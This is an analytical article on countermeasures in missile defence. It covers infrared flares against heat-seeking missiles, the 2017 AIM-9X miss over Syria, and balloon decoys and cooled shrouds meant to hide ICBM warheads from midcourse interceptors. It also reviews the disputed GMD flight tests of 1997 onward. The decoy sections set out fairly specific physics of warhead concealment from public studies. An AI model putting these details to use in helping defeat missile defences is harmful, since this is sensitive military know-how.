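Engineers often have to use a substitute for an enemy missile. The early Sidewinder was a relatively good substitute for the Soviet Atoll, which closely copied it. *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL (AA-2)*, a declassified American memorandum, describes how analysts simulated the Atoll from Sidewinder data and concluded that existing American flares had a substantial effect on it. FTD (1974), a report from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, covers later trials of real Atolls at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Testers used standard American flares against the Atolls and compared the results with those for American Falcon missiles.

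White gives an example of a substitute that misled people. In the early 1970s, American testers wanted to know whether an infrared jammer could protect aircraft from newer missiles. This kind of jammer is a flashing heat source on the aircraft that gives the missile's seeker a false direction. The testers fired 17 Redeyes, American shoulder-launched missiles, at a target drone with its jammer on, and all 17 missed. They switched the jammer off for the eighteenth shot, and that missile hit.

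By the usual statistics, 17 misses in 17 shots show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at least 84%. But the wide misses happened because the jammer overloaded a stage in the missile's electronics, and only the Redeye had this weakness. The Redeye also worked at a shorter wavelength, where a jammer can more easily outshine an aircraft. Later missiles with the same type of scanning missed less often and by smaller distances. Using an American missile in place of an enemy one made this test too easy, just as using American flares in place of Soviet ones had made the AIM-9P designers' test too easy.

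Even with the right hardware, most tests reproduce only part of an engagement. Engineers often mount a seeker in a van or under an aircraft and record how it responds to real flares. The distance to the target stays nearly constant in these tests, whereas a real missile closes in within seconds while the flares separate from the aircraft. A computer simulation can include the approach, but its accuracy depends on its models of the missile, the aircraft and the flares. If engineers have measured only American flares, the simulated flares will behave like American ones too, though an enemy's may not.

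### The Sidewinder that missed over Syria

On 18 June 2017, Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel of the US Navy fired an AIM-9X, the latest Sidewinder, at a Syrian Su-22 attack jet that had just bombed American-backed forces near Raqqa. The missile missed, even though it has an imaging seeker and the Su-22 is a much older design. Tremel then shot the jet down with a radar-guided AIM-120.

The press soon blamed flares. The Dupuy Institute's *New Details of Shoot Down* (2017) summarised a CNN report that flares released by the Syrian pilot had caused the miss. In *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?*, Lawrence (2017) repeated a suggestion from *Popular Mechanics* that the United States had calibrated the missile to American flares rather than Soviet ones, but said he had no idea how plausible this was. The National Interest connected the miss to Manclark's story, but its only evidence about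 the AIM-9X was his remark that weapons still in service had similar problems.

Accounts of what Tremel said conflict. Business Insider's *US Navy pilot explains how he shot down a Syrian fighter jet* reports, without quoting him directly, that he said the Syrian jet released flares and the missile missed. The Boresight (2017), a blog, quotes a press interview that describes the missile as "apparently lured away by decoy flares", but that phrase is the reporter's. According to a press report reposted on FighterControl, an aviation forum, Tremel told a naval aviation conference in September 2017 that he lost the missile's smoke trail and had no idea what happened to it. In Navy Times' *The inside story of how a US Navy pilot shot down* (2018), he recalled, "I thought I might have been too close", and said he had also wondered whether the missile reached the jet but its fuse didn't work in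 time.

The War Zone's *Here’s The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down*, which summarises the conference panel, says that the pilots didn't mention any flares from the Su-22. They described only American flares, which Tremel had released in front of the Syrian jet as a warning when he flew close over it three times. Early reports may have confused the two aircraft, although nobody has shown that they did. The War Zone considers a malfunction more likely and says that the Navy tests its missiles against many kinds of decoy, but it doesn't say whether these include flares made in Russia or Syria.

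The reports also disagree about distance. Lawrence gives 1.5 miles when the pilot locked on, and CNN gives half a mile when he fired. Half a mile would fit Tremel's suspicion that he was too close, but it doesn't rule out flares.

Missiles also miss for many other reasons. The National Interest quotes figures showing that a third of the older Sidewinders fired in the 1991 Gulf War missed. The radar-guided Sparrow hit 80 to 90% of its targets during development but only 8% in 340 launches early in the Vietnam War. The article doesn't separate the effect of countermeasures from that of faults and bad firing positions. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that the AIM-9X has trouble with Soviet-made flares. The cockpit recordings might settle the question, but the Navy told The War Zone that they were classified.

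### Newer flares and what remains secret

Flare makers are now developing combinations of flares for use against more advanced seekers. JED (2025), an electronic warfare trade journal, reported in July that the French company Lacroix had worked with the French defence procurement agency to develop a family of flares against shoulder-fired missiles. One type dazzles the seeker with a flash, and another fills its view with additional hot points. Two more then present a false target while the aircraft turns away. The company says it has demonstrated prototypes of all four. The description of how they affect a seeker also comes from Lacroix, and it does not specify which seekers the company used or how often the flares worked.

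Barone (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's CIRCM and the evolution of IR countermeasures*, writes that Russia's Verba missile compares three infrared bands. He calls flares "necessary but no longer sufficient" for helicopters and describes the move to lasers that track the missile and disturb its seeker. The article concerns one manufacturer's laser system, but White similarly predicted in 2012 that imaging missiles would require flares and jammers together. A laser does not have to imitate an aircraft's heat, but it needs a warning system that detects the missile in time and reports its direction accurately.

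There are few independent checks on these claims. White's textbook leaves out the exact bands of particular missiles because they are classified, and *Pyrotechnic Countermeasures* (Koch, 2006), a review of advanced flares and the seekers they have to defeat, draws only on unclassified work. The AIM-9X's hit rates are also secret. A government would have reason to hide a failure for as long as an opponent could exploit it, so the absence of published failures is not evidence that the missile resists foreign flares. Manclark said he could discuss the AIM-9P because it was out of service.

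## Warheads among decoys in space: what the sensors measure and what the attacker can change

Drag makes foil and flares fall behind the aircraft that drop them. A long-range missile's warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where a balloon weighing half a kilogram keeps pace with a warhead weighing a tonne. The United States relies on interceptors that work only in this part of the flight, so it can't use drag to tell the warhead from any decoys.

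The system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, grew out of the plan that the Union of Concerned Scientists and a group at MIT criticised in 2000. Each interceptor is a rocket carrying a kill vehicle, a small homing craft that destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

Once a missile's engines stop, gravity is the only significant force on the objects it releases. The pull of gravity on an object is proportional to its mass, but so is the force needed to accelerate it, so two objects released at the same place and velocity follow the same path whatever they weigh. For a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States, this coasting phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025).

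Drag depends on an object's size, shape and speed but not on its mass, so it slows the lighter of two equal-sized balloons more. A half-kilogram balloon loses speed about 2,000 times as fast as the same balloon with a one-tonne warhead inside. The effect is tiny at first because the air is so thin. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that by the time they had fallen to 250 km, drag would have slowed a half-kilogram balloon three metres across by about 1 metre per second and a 5 kg balloon by 0.1 metres per second. A radar with a 3 cm wavelength, directly ahead of the objects, could detect these reductions in speed as Doppler shifts of 67 Hz and 7 Hz.

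By then the defence has almost no time left. In 2000, planners hoped to build a kill vehicle that could work down to an altitude of 130 km. A warhead falling at 2.5 km per second drops from 250 km to 130 km in 48 seconds, but an interceptor flying from North Dakota to a point near San Francisco needed at least six and a half minutes. The interceptor would have had to launch while the balloons were still about 1,050 km up.

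The defence could fire early and redirect the kill vehicles once drag had exposed the lightest balloons. But it would have to decide how many interceptors to launch before it knew how many balloons drag would expose in time. The United States has since put four interceptors in California, which would have a shorter flight to San Francisco, but the other forty are in Alaska.

An interceptor that works inside the atmosphere can wait for drag to separate light decoys from the warhead, but it can protect only a small area, such as a single city or military base. The American Physical Society says that air strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor has to be based very close to the target to reach the warhead in that time.

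### What the radar and the kill vehicle measure

A ground radar measures an object's distance, its speed along the line of sight and the strength of its echo. The most useful radars for discrimination work in the X band, at wavelengths of about 3 cm. Such a radar with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz can separate two objects whose distances differ by only 15 cm. It is much worse at separating objects side by side. With an antenna 12 metres across, its beam is about 2.5 km wide at a distance of 1,000 km, and the echoes of two balloons at the same distance within that beam merge.

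Changes in the echo also show how an object spins or wobbles, and sometimes its rough shape. But radio waves do not pass through even a thin metal coating, so the radar measures only the outside of a metal-coated balloon.

The kill vehicle carries an infrared telescope. The American Physical Society says that the warhead and the objects around it appear as points of light about one minute before impact and show no shape until the last few seconds. Basic optics gives a similar answer. At a closing speed of 10 km per second, the kill vehicle is 600 km from the warhead one minute before impact. A telescope 25 cm across, working at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, can make out details one metre wide only within about 25 km, a distance the kill vehicle reaches two and a half seconds before impact.

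Until then, the kill vehicle can only measure each point's brightness and how it varies, and estimate the point's temperature by comparing its brightness at different wavelengths. Its computer compares these readings with a stored description of how the warhead should look, and also uses any information sent from the ground over a limited radio link.

### How paint sets the temperature

In steady sunlight, the temperature of an empty sphere depends on its surface coating, so an object's temperature may not reveal what it is made of or what it contains.

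A sphere of radius r presents a disc of area πr² to the Sun. It absorbs απr²S watts, where S is the solar flux of 1,361 watts per square metre and α is the absorptivity, the fraction of sunlight that the surface absorbs. The sphere radiates heat from its whole surface at a rate of 4πr²εσT⁴. Here T is the temperature in kelvin, ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect radiator, and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The temperature settles when the sphere radiates as much heat as it absorbs:

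T = [αS/(4εσ)]^(1/4)

The sphere's temperature therefore doesn't depend on its radius or mass. If α and ε are equal, the sphere settles at 278 K, or 5 °C. A coating with an α/ε of 0.25 lowers this to 197 K, and one with a ratio of 4 raises it to 394 K. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, the hottest of these spheres is about 40 times as bright as the coldest, if they have the same size and emissivity.

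The formula ignores heat from the Earth. The Union of Concerned Scientists set out the full heat balance in an appendix and obtained 227 K for a sphere covered in white titanium dioxide paint, 314 K for black paint and 454 K for shiny aluminium foil.

Mass affects how quickly an object reaches its final temperature. A light balloon needs about a minute, while a one-tonne warhead barely changes temperature during the whole flight. A defender could use this difference to recognise a heavy object, but the attacker can remove it by choosing a coating that makes the balloons' final temperature the same as their temperature when they left the missile. A light balloon's temperature then stays steady too.

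### A warhead inside one of many balloons

The Union of Concerned Scientists used these facts to design an anti-simulation attack, in which the attacker puts the warhead in a metal-coated balloon and releases it along with many empty ones.

The study assumed a missile that could carry a one-tonne warhead and about 100 kg of decoys. That was enough for about 15 sturdy balloons, at 6 kg each including release equipment, or as many as 100 light ones.

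For an attack in daylight, the study considered aluminium balloons with white paint on 21 to 26% of the surface. Their temperatures would settle within a range of about 10 K around room temperature. The warhead would also start at room temperature, so it would exchange little heat with its balloon. A warhead with 3 square metres of surface covered in shiny foil, 10 K warmer than its balloon, would pass only about 6 watts to it by radiation, while the balloon would receive nearly 10,000 watts of sunlight. The study found that the warhead changed its balloon's temperature about as much as a small change in the amount of white paint would.

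The warhead's temperature drifts slowly during the flight, which could in principle give it away. In one of the study's examples, this drift would change the balloon's temperature by 0.0007 K per minute. NASA flew similar balloons in the 1960s, and its engineers calculated a difference of about 50 K between the hottest and coldest parts of a single balloon.

Hiding the warhead is harder in the Earth's shadow, where every empty sphere near the Earth settles at about 180 K, whatever its surface coating. A foil-covered warhead at room temperature would raise its balloon to 187 K. The study proposed insulating the warhead better and using balloons of different shapes. A polished silver surface on the warhead and white paint on the balloon would reduce the difference to 0.5 K, while varying the shapes would spread the balloons' temperatures over at least 10 K, the same broad-spread strategy as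 in the first section's example.

The radar might still detect the warhead by its effect on the balloon's motion. A loose warhead would bump into the skin and jolt the balloon. The study proposed tying the warhead in place, making the empty balloons spin and wobble as well, and fitting small weights inside them. A light shell with weights in the right places can wobble like a heavy object, because the wobble of a freely spinning rigid body depends on how its mass is distributed and not on the total.

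The balloon argument is less certain about motion than about temperature. The study supported its claims about temperature with detailed calculations, but for motion it mostly listed techniques and gave few figures for how closely the empty balloons had to match the one holding the warhead. It also proposed such balloons without testing them against a real radar.

### A warhead too cold to detect

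The study's other method was to prevent the kill vehicle from detecting the warhead at all. The attacker would cover the warhead with an insulated shroud cooled to 77 K with liquid nitrogen. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this would reduce the warhead's infrared emission at least a millionfold. Planck's law gives a factor of about 1.1 million at a wavelength of 10 micrometres.

The brightness of a distant point falls with the square of the distance, so a millionfold drop in emission shortens the detection range a thousandfold. A kill vehicle that could detect the bare warhead at 600 km would have to come within 600 metres to detect the shrouded one. At 10 km per second, it would cover that distance in 0.06 seconds. Ground radars could still track the shroud and guide the kill vehicle to the right area, but it would detect the target too late to steer into it.

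The shroud also reflects light and heat from the Sun and the Earth, so the attacker has to point it so that the reflections miss the approaching kill vehicle. If stray reflections left the shroud 1% as bright as a bare warhead, the detection range would fall only tenfold, to 60 km. The kill vehicle would have six seconds to steer, which might still be too few. The millionfold figure depends on how well the attacker controls both the shroud's direction and its temperature. Small errors in the balloons' temperatures matter much less, because the attacker wants those temperatures to vary.

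### How quickly the interceptors run out

If the defence cannot pick out the warhead, it can try to shoot at everything. The American Physical Society counted 44 interceptors in February 2025. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* says the 44th was installed in November 2017, so the number had not grown in more than seven years. The Pentagon plans to deploy 21 interceptors of a new type, which Military Times reported was about 18 months late.

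The American Physical Society says the defence would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not identify. At four each, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects. If the attacker hides one warhead among 50 matching balloons, the defence has an 11 in 51 chance, or about 22%, of firing at the warhead.

Firing four interceptors at each object makes sense when the defence has identified its target, but it is a poor choice here. Suppose each interceptor independently has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Four interceptors then destroy their target 94% of the time, but the warhead is among the objects engaged only 22% of the time, so the chance of destroying it is 20%. Firing one interceptor at each of 44 objects raises that chance to 43%, but leaves no interceptors for a second missile. If the attacker launches ten missiles, each with one warhead and 50 balloons, the defence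 can engage 11 of the 510 objects at four interceptors each, and each warhead has a 2% chance of being engaged.

A small flaw in the disguise does not help the defender much. In the night attack, suppose the balloons' temperatures are spread evenly over 10 K and the warhead makes its own balloon 0.5 K warmer. If the defender knows this and fires at the 11 warmest balloons, the warhead is among them about 27% of the time, compared with 22% without the extra warmth.

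### Does the attacker have the advantage?

The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the attacker has an advantage whatever countermeasure he chooses, because the defence has to commit to a design first, it has to work the first time, and people expect more of it than of the attack.

Events since 2000 support the point that the defender commits to a design first. An attacker has had plenty of time to study the American design before choosing decoys. According to the American Physical Society, the Pentagon made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix its kill vehicle, and it cancelled the latest redesign in 2019. Meanwhile North Korea, which had failed to put a small satellite into orbit in 1998, developed missiles able to reach the United States.

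But the defence can change its software and its stored description of a warhead much faster than it can build a radar, and it doesn't have to announce the change. The attacker can't repack his balloons after launch. New software can help, however, only if the sensors still record some difference between the warhead's balloon and the others.

The attacker, like the defender, has to succeed on the first try. The study predicted that he would avoid testing his balloons in flight, because the United States could watch. He would then rely on ground tests to show that dozens of balloons would inflate and separate properly in space. If they didn't, the warhead might be easy to find.

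The attacker can tolerate such a failure more easily, because he needs only one success. Suppose the defence always stops a warhead when the balloons fail, but only 22% of the time when they work. The balloons would then have to fail in at least 94% of attacks for the defence to meet the 2000 plan's 95% requirement. Even a very unreliable countermeasure would therefore keep the defence from meeting it.

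How much this matters depends on the purpose of the defence. A president deciding whether to risk war with a nuclear-armed country needs to be nearly certain the defence will work. For a city already under attack, a 22% chance of survival is far better than none. The Union of Concerned Scientists conceded that a defence meant only to limit damage did not strictly need to be highly effective, though it thought the harm done by deploying one would probably outweigh the benefit. The American Physical Society noted that a limited defence might have some value for deterrence or bargaining, but did not study the question.

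### What a weaker state could build

The arithmetic depends on the balloons working. A country that has only just built a long-range missile might fail to make its decoys inflate, separate cleanly or match one another. Some historical evidence supports this doubt. By early 1964 the United States was reportedly spending $300–400 million a year on countermeasures, and the designers of NASA's 30-metre Echo I balloon satellite had to double the planned thickness of its plastic to make it inflate reliably.

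The Union of Concerned Scientists, which reported both facts, replied that the early American programmes had a harder job. They had to defeat nuclear-armed interceptors, which worked both inside and above the atmosphere and only had to explode within a few kilometres of the target. The Union also expected balloons three metres across to inflate reliably with the thinner plastic. NASA's smaller satellites, 3.7 metres across, were close to what an attacker would need, and their designs had been public for more than thirty years. Britain's Chevaline, a countermeasure system for its submarine missiles, reportedly went further by hiding both warheads and heavy decoys in balloons among many empty ones.

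The study's broadest reply was that a country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead had already solved harder problems. This argument is persuasive about materials and basic skills but less so about reliability, because building rocket engines gives engineers no practice in unfolding 50 balloons in a vacuum. Britain also had far more experience with missiles and warheads than North Korea had in 2000.

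The US Intelligence Community took a similar view of what such countries could do in *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). It expected North Korea, Iran and Iraq to rely at first on "readily available technology", including chaff, low-power jammers and simple balloon decoys, and judged that they could develop countermeasures from it "by the time they flight test their missiles". The Union of Concerned Scientists added the step of putting the warhead inside a balloon, which the report did not mention, and called it only slightly more difficult.

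The estimate also recorded a dissent from some analysts, who thought that emphasising what countries "could" develop gave too much weight to missiles that might never appear. They had a point about timing. Most analysts in 1999 believed that Iran could test an intercontinental missile within a few years, but in 2025 the American Physical Society still described Iran as having the capacity to develop one. A forecast that countries "could" develop countermeasures may have been just as premature.

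US intelligence agencies did not know that North Korea's 1998 rocket had a third stage until it flew, and they admitted that they were better at predicting that a country would build a missile than at predicting its configuration. Analysts who can miss a rocket stage are unlikely to know the paint and shape of decoy balloons that have never flown.

By 2025 the main concern was North Korea. According to the American Physical Society, US intelligence agencies judged that North Korea had probably developed countermeasures, though it had not demonstrated them in long-range missile tests. It had shown that it could deliberately break up a rocket stage, and the fragments could surround a warhead and give similar radar echoes. The society's study group thought that decoys built to look like a bare warhead might need flight tests, but that ground tests, which a country could conduct out of sight,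 would be enough for balloons that enclose the warhead.

The group concluded that the American system could not be expected to work reliably against any but the simplest attacks in the 15 years the study considered. This conclusion supports the findings of 2000 but is only partly independent of them. Steve Fetter, a physicist, belonged to both study groups, one of the later group's co-chairs worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the later assessment cites the earlier one on balloons. Its criticism of the system as a whole also draws on government audits and a 2012 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

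The Pentagon's own test office is more favourable. The American Physical Society quotes the office as saying the full system can defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The disagreement is partly about whether balloons count as simple, since a countermeasure can be easy to build but hard to defeat.

### The case for combining sensors

Supporters of missile defence can reply that the attacker has to deceive every sensor at once. A balloon at the right temperature may still not wobble like a warhead, and the weight of a heater that corrects its temperature may change its motion. The National Academies' 2012 review, as described by the American Physical Society, proposed a system based on this idea. X-band radars and infrared sensors would watch the objects together for much of the flight, and ground stations would keep sending the combined results to the kill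 vehicle. The defence would fire, check the result and fire again.

The benefit can be large even if no single measurement is decisive. Suppose again that there are 50 balloons and one warhead, and the defence engages the 11 objects with the highest scores. The empty balloons' scores follow a bell curve, and the warhead's average score is some number of standard deviations above theirs.

| How much higher the warhead scores, in standard deviations | Chance that the defence engages it |
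|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 98% |

If four independent measurements each separate the warhead from the decoys by one standard deviation, together they separate it by two, which raises the chance from 58% to 88%. An attacker whose balloons are only roughly similar would therefore struggle to fool a defence with several good sensors.

Combining clues helps much less if the disguise is good. In the night attack, the warhead's extra 0.5 K is only 0.17 times the standard deviation of the balloons' temperatures. Four independent clues of that size would raise the chance of engaging the warhead to about 33%, and reaching 88% would take about 130 of them. Watching for longer doesn't supply new clues of this kind, because the temperature spread comes from differences between the balloons. The metal skin also hides the warhead from both the radar and the infrared telescope,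 so a second type of sensor may add less than it seems to.

Checking the result of the first shots could provide better information, because hitting a one-tonne warhead should produce a different flash from hitting an empty balloon. The United States has put small infrared detectors on commercial satellites to record these flashes. The American Physical Society thought the detectors might distinguish a warhead from a light balloon, but was less sure they could distinguish it from a piece of the rocket.

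The existing system has only part of what the National Academies proposed. CSIS describes software that already combines data from sensors around the world. The American Physical Society says the system still lacks continuous X-band coverage and has little ability to combine ground radar data with the kill vehicle's infrared readings. The new radar in Alaska can track several missiles at once, but it gives less detail than an X-band radar because its wavelength is longer. The planned interceptor will probably have a better radio link.

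The current American programme, Golden Dome, would add layers of defence. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said the present capability was limited and becoming less effective against more advanced threats. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that cheaper launches and advances in sensors, computing and artificial intelligence have made a layered defence achievable today. Better sensors and computers would help find small differences between balloons, but they can't identify the warhead by a difference the attacker has removed.

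Interceptors in orbit could avoid the problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. Army Recognition, a trade publication, reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that keeping 7,800 of these interceptors in orbit would take about 30,000 satellites over 20 years, because drag would force their replacement about every five years. The American Physical Society calculated that such a defence would need at least 1,600 interceptors to stop one of North Korea's solid-fuel missiles and about 16,000 to stop ten launched together. Any missile that got past them would still release its warhead and balloons, and the design the budget office priced retains ground-based midcourse interceptors to deal with those.

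## Missile defence flight tests, 1997 to 2026: what was flown and what it showed

In June 1997, in the first flight test of what became Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the Pentagon sent an infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys. A competing sensor flew past a similar group seven months later. As far as public records show, no other flight test of the system through 2018 made it as hard to tell the warhead from the decoys. Neither flight was an intercept attempt. The intercept tests used far fewer decoys, all easy to recognise, and people still disagree about what the hits prove.

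### The June 1997 sensor test

An engineer's lawsuit and a physicist's letter to the White House turned the first test into a public dispute. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed the test, and its 2002 report, *Missile Defense: Review of Results and Limitations of an Early National Missile Defense Flight Test*, explains how the test worked.

The test, called Integrated Flight Test 1A, used a sensor built by Boeing. A rocket carried the sensor above the atmosphere, where it collected infrared signals from the objects for about 54 seconds. Boeing processed the recording on the ground. Its automatic tracking software wasn't ready, so an engineer worked out by hand which signals belonged to which object. Software from a subcontractor, TRW, then extracted features from each object's signal and compared them with reference data, which TRW had produced by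 simulating 1,000 times how the objects would look. The software ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead, and TRW reported that the mock warhead came first.

This was one correct choice among ten objects, counting the rocket stage that had released the others, so a random choice would have had a 10% chance of being right. TRW also knew what the objects were and roughly how they would fly, information a defender in a real attack would not have.

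The sensor's detectors ran 20 to 30% warmer than Boeing wanted, and its power supply added noise that looked like extra objects. The false alarm rate was more than 200 times Boeing's limit. Boeing nevertheless described the sensor's performance as "excellent" in August 1997, and later explained that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data under those conditions. The GAO hired experts from Utah State University, who partly agreed with Boeing. They calculated that the extra warmth shortened the detection range by only about 7%, but they did not study whether the sensor could still tell a warhead from a decoy.

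TRW based its reported success on only about a third of the signals. Most of the omitted signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and signals dropped out. TRW also removed the reference data for the omitted moments. This second cut had a technical reason, because the software compared each object with its expected appearance at the same moment of the flight and did not need reference data for moments without signals.

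It is harder to explain why TRW left out some of the last few seconds, and the GAO heard several reasons. A review panel said that objects had begun to leave the sensor's view, but the GAO found from the recording that the gap began several seconds earlier. Boeing said that the images had blurred as the sensor flew past, which wouldn't happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for its target. The engineer who sued TRW said that the software had picked a decoy in those seconds.

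In April 1998 the contractors released an analysis that included some of the missing seconds. During those seconds a decoy rose in the ranking, although the mock warhead stayed first. The GAO could not determine whether the decoy would have overtaken the mock warhead if TRW had used more of the recording. Walker (2003), a letter from the head of the GAO, identifies the decoy as a medium balloon. *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8* (Wright and Gronlund, 2002), by two scientists at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded from the published data that the medium balloons were about as bright as the mock warhead.

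The contractors had noticed the rise by December 1997 and warned that the software might choose the same object in a later intercept test. TRW changed the model that generated the reference data. With the new data, the mock warhead scored higher and the software selected it. The change may have corrected a mistake in the model. But TRW made it after the flight, knowing which object was the mock warhead, so success on the same recording was no longer much evidence that the software would work on a new one.

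### Two reviews that depended on prior knowledge

Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the programme office, tested TRW's software in 48 simulated attacks. The software met its requirement in 45 of them, or 94%, according to GAO's *Missile Defense: Review of Allegations about an Early National Missile Defense Flight Test* (2002), a companion report from the same day. In all 48, Nichols gave the software perfect reference data in advance on the features the warhead and decoys would display. The attacks were also simple, of the kind the Pentagon expected from "nations of concern" before 2010. Nichols left out the group of decoys flown in 1997 because it was more complex than anything the contractors had to design for.

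An investigator doubted that a support contractor could be fully objective, so the programme office asked for a second review. The Phase One Engineering Team, a panel of five scientists from government-funded research centres, had two months to do it. The team wrote its own versions of the critical parts of the software and got essentially the same results as TRW.

The panel used the same third of the signals, which Boeing and then TRW had already processed, rather than the raw recording. It built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. Its agreement with TRW is good evidence that TRW did the calculation correctly, but not that the signals and simulations were sound. A panel member told the GAO that using the contractors' data was appropriate because nobody had accused them of tampering with the raw data. That is a reasonable answer to the charge the panel was investigating,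 but it doesn't make the panel's result an independent check on discrimination.

The panel also called the software "fragile" because it was unlikely to work unless the reference data closely matched the signals. The panel warned that a defender might not always have such good information, but still predicted that the software would find the warhead in the first intercept test "if target objects deployed as expected". In the 1997 test, one medium balloon had only partly inflated, and a small replica of the warhead had moved differently than planned.

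The prediction was never tested. Boeing became the system's lead contractor and chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own, and the first intercept test carried one decoy instead of eight.

Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, told the GAO that a warhead and its decoys probably look different in infrared, but that the differences are hard to predict and then to measure accurately. This is a problem even when nobody disguises the objects. An attacker can make it worse by changing their appearance, as with the painted balloons in the previous section.

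### What the GAO concluded about the allegations

Nira Schwartz, the engineer who sued, had joined TRW in 1995. In February 1996 she reported that a planned addition to the software failed to extract the features of various objects, and she demanded that TRW tell the government. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. She later added claims about the 1997 flight. TRW dropped the planned addition that October, saying it needed more computing power than the kill vehicle had.

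In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join her lawsuit. According to the GAO, the department's lawyers relied mainly on the two technical reviews. Neither review had tested TRW's software on the raw flight data, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the software worked.

In May 2000 Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, wrote to the White House accusing the contractors and the programme office of tampering with the flight data and altering the analysis. He also said the objects showed no differences the sensor could use to find the warhead, and that officials had removed decoys from later tests to hide this.

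The GAO found that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the main results and limitations in writing between August 1997 and April 1998. Officials said that the contractors had described all the problems to them in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the conversations. The GAO reached no conclusion on whether the software had picked out the warhead. It said that nobody had independently verified the claim and that it lacked the engineers and computers to do so itself.

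Representative Howard Berman, who had requested one of the reports, was dissatisfied. He had asked whether TRW or anyone connected with it had falsified or covered up test data, but the GAO instead examined whether the contractors had disclosed the results and limitations. In letters in 2002 and 2003, Berman complained that the GAO had put important findings in an appendix and relied on a poorly documented meeting.

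Walker replied that a court would decide whether anyone had made false claims, and that the GAO tried not to interfere with pending cases. He said the GAO had found no evidence of wrongdoing, that two examinations he ordered had confirmed the work met auditing standards, and that the report needed no changes. In 2005 a technical analyst on the GAO's team sided with Berman.

The GAO's reports therefore neither prove fraud nor rule it out. They also provide little evidence about whether the system can tell warheads from decoys, because even a fully disclosed test can show very little.

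### From nine objects to two

The programme office originally planned to use the same nine objects in the first two intercept tests, in October 1999 and January 2000. The GAO compared this plan with what flew. Its count of objects excludes the rocket stage, which the kill vehicle also had to recognise.

| Object | Flown in each sensor test | Planned for each intercept test | Flown in each intercept test |
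|---|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rigid replica of the warhead | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Small replica, released from a canister | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium balloon | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Small balloon, released from a canister | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Officials attributed the reduction to the Welch Panel, a group of 16 experts, including retired senior officers, led by Larry Welch of the Institute for Defense Analyses. In February 1998 the panel reported that American programmes had not shown they could reliably destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The panel wanted the programmes to hit simple targets first. The head of the missile defence organisation said the panel also advised removing every decoy from the early tests, but the manager of the National Missile Defense programme decided to keep one.

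This is sound engineering advice. Suppose a kill vehicle can steer into its target half the time and, against difficult decoys, picks the right target half the time. In four tests against a lone warhead, it has a 94% chance of hitting at least once. With difficult decoys, this falls to 68%. A miss is also easier to diagnose when there is only one thing to hit, and engineers who can't yet steer into a known target gain little from making it harder to find.

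The Welch Panel advised leaving discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys, out of the tests, so it is misleading to count the resulting hits as evidence that the system can do it.

Raytheon recommended keeping all nine objects in the group, because removing some meant revising its software and it was confident it could find the warhead among them. One senior official also wanted a more complete test. Another said that the office wasn't concerned about discrimination at the time, since the expected opponents could only build simple targets. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1999 intelligence estimate, which judged that such countries could develop balloon decoys.

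Boeing and TRW had recommended a smaller group of the mock warhead, the large balloon and the two small ones in December 1997, two months before the Welch Panel reported. That month they also briefed the programme office on the decoy whose rank had risen. The timing lends some support to Postol's charge that the programme removed decoys its sensor couldn't handle. But the contractors also had a documented practical reason for dropping the medium balloons, which were old and had failed to deploy properly in several tests.

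The plan for later tests is stronger evidence for the critics than the timing is. The Pentagon said it would make the tests harder once the system could hit a target. Wright and Gronlund published a May 2000 Pentagon chart of the objects planned for the flights, and the medium balloons and replicas did not appear in any of the later planned tests. The wish to begin with simple tests explains why the first ones left these objects out, but not why the whole plan did.

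### Balloons brighter and dimmer than the warhead

Brightness is one of the few features that the kill vehicle can measure from a distance. In *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019), Wright, a co-director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, collected what was publicly known about the decoys. The comparison below uses figures from that paper and from an earlier one he wrote with Gronlund.

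| Object | Diameter | Infrared brightness (mock warhead = 1) | Flown in intercept tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large balloon | 2.2 m | about 6 | 1999–2000 |
| Second large balloon | 1.7 m | more than 3 | 2001–2002 |
| Rocket stage | not given | about 3 | yes |
| Medium balloon | about 0.9 m | about 1 | none through 2018 |
| Small balloon | 0.6 m | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2002 |

The diameter of the medium balloon and the brightness of the second large one are estimates that assume the balloons had similar coatings. On that assumption, their brightness is proportional to their cross-sectional area, so a balloon 0.9 metres across is about a sixth as bright as one 2.2 metres across. To match this warhead, an attacker would only have to use a balloon about 0.9 metres across or put a different coating on a larger one.

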